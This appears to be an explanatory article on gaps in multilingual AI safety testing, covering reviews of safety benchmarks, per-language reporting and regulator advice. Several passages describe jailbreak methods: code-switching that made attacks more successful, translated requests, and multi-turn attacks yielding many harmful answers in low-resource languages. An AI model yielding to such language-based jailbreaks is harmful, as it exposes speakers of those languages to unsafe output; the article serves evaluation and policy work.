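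Eighteen of the 27 safety tests don't account for dialect or code-switching. This matters because many people in India, Singapore and West Africa mix languages in ordinary conversation. Mustafa and Wu cite an experiment in which mixing languages within a sentence made attacks on models 46.7 percent more successful than attacks in English alone. Those were deliberate attacks, so the figure doesn't measure how often ordinary code-switching leads to an unsafe answer.

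Some of these counts depend on judgement. Mustafa scored every test from 0 to 2 on nine features, and Wu independently rescored 12 of the tests. They gave the same score 51 percent of the time. Their weighted kappa was 0.43, which they call moderate, on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Their scores were within one point 92 percent of the time, but two people scoring at random on a three-point scale would be that close about 78 percent of the time.

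Agreement on dialect and code-switching was particularly low, at 0.21. Mustafa and Wu then clarified their definitions and rescored the tests, so the count of 18 is probably more reliable than that score suggests. I would still treat it as "roughly two-thirds".

Their scores also show that designers of safety tests are fairly open about differences between languages. Nineteen of the 27 tests got full marks for reporting results by language. The seven that scored zero each cover only one language, so they had no differences to report. These differences are lost later, when a developer publishes one combined score, as Anthropic did for the seven languages in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1. For example, the guardrail WildGuard had an F1 of .79 in Singlish and .02 in Tamil on one Singaporean test. An average of .41 would make it look mediocre in both languages and hide that it is fairly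 good in Singlish but useless in Tamil.

Comparisons between languages can mislead when the test material differs. In one contest, classifiers did better in Bodo than in English, helped by more consistent labels (a kappa of 0.63 compared with 0.37). This is a good reason not to assume that results in a small language must be poor. But the Bodo posts were also easier, so the scores don't show that the same platform would protect a Bodo speaker better than an English speaker.

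### Checking a claim of coverage

A developer may say that it tested a model in 14 languages even if it used far better questions in some than in others. In *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026) therefore examined the Hausa, Swahili and French parts of 20 datasets separately. They looked at who wrote the text, whether native speakers had checked it, whether labellers agreed, and whether others could obtain the data.

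Among the datasets examined, one with a large total could have only a few hundred machine-translated questions in one language, checked by a single person. Some datasets that seemed independent reused the same original text. One project treated Hausa and Swahili identically, but while its Swahili translations passed its own quality threshold, its Hausa translations of policy material did not. None of the datasets had native Hausa or Swahili material on self-harm or sexual content, so a developer could use all of them and still not know how its model responds to a suicidal person writing in Hausa.

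*The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026), an analysis of 51 collections of tests, found that the Ethiopic and Myanmar scripts each appear in no more than three. Its description of safety coverage in low-resource languages as "effectively nonexistent" is too strong, since AfriHate alone contains labelled hate speech in 15 African languages. But AfriHate tests whether software recognises hateful tweets, and a model could do well on this test and still give a Tigrinya speaker dangerous medical advice.

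Good results on a familiar test can also create false confidence. Onuoha and colleagues compare results for a 2023-era model, which gave unsafe responses to about 83 percent of Swahili jailbreak attempts, with those from a 2026 study by Marx and Dunaiski. The newer models in that study mostly resisted single translated requests, but when the attack continued over several turns, between 42 and 71 percent of responses in low-resource languages were harmful, depending on the model and language. Developers seem to have fixed the problem that was easiest to test. Long conversations are difficult to make safe in English too, so language may explain only part of the remaining failures.

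Mustafa and Wu advise regulators considering AI safety standards to account for differences between languages. They don't identify any law or code that already requires AI developers to publish results by language, but they reviewed tests rather than legislation, so such a requirement may have been in force in 2026.

A requirement to disclose performance by language would need to cover more than a score. For each language, a developer could publish how many questions it asked, who wrote them, how often the model gave unsafe answers and how often it declined harmless questions. The number of questions matters because a model that gives no unsafe answers to 30 questions could still have an unsafe answer rate of nearly 10 percent. If it gives none to 300 questions, the rate for questions of that kind is unlikely to be above 1 percent.
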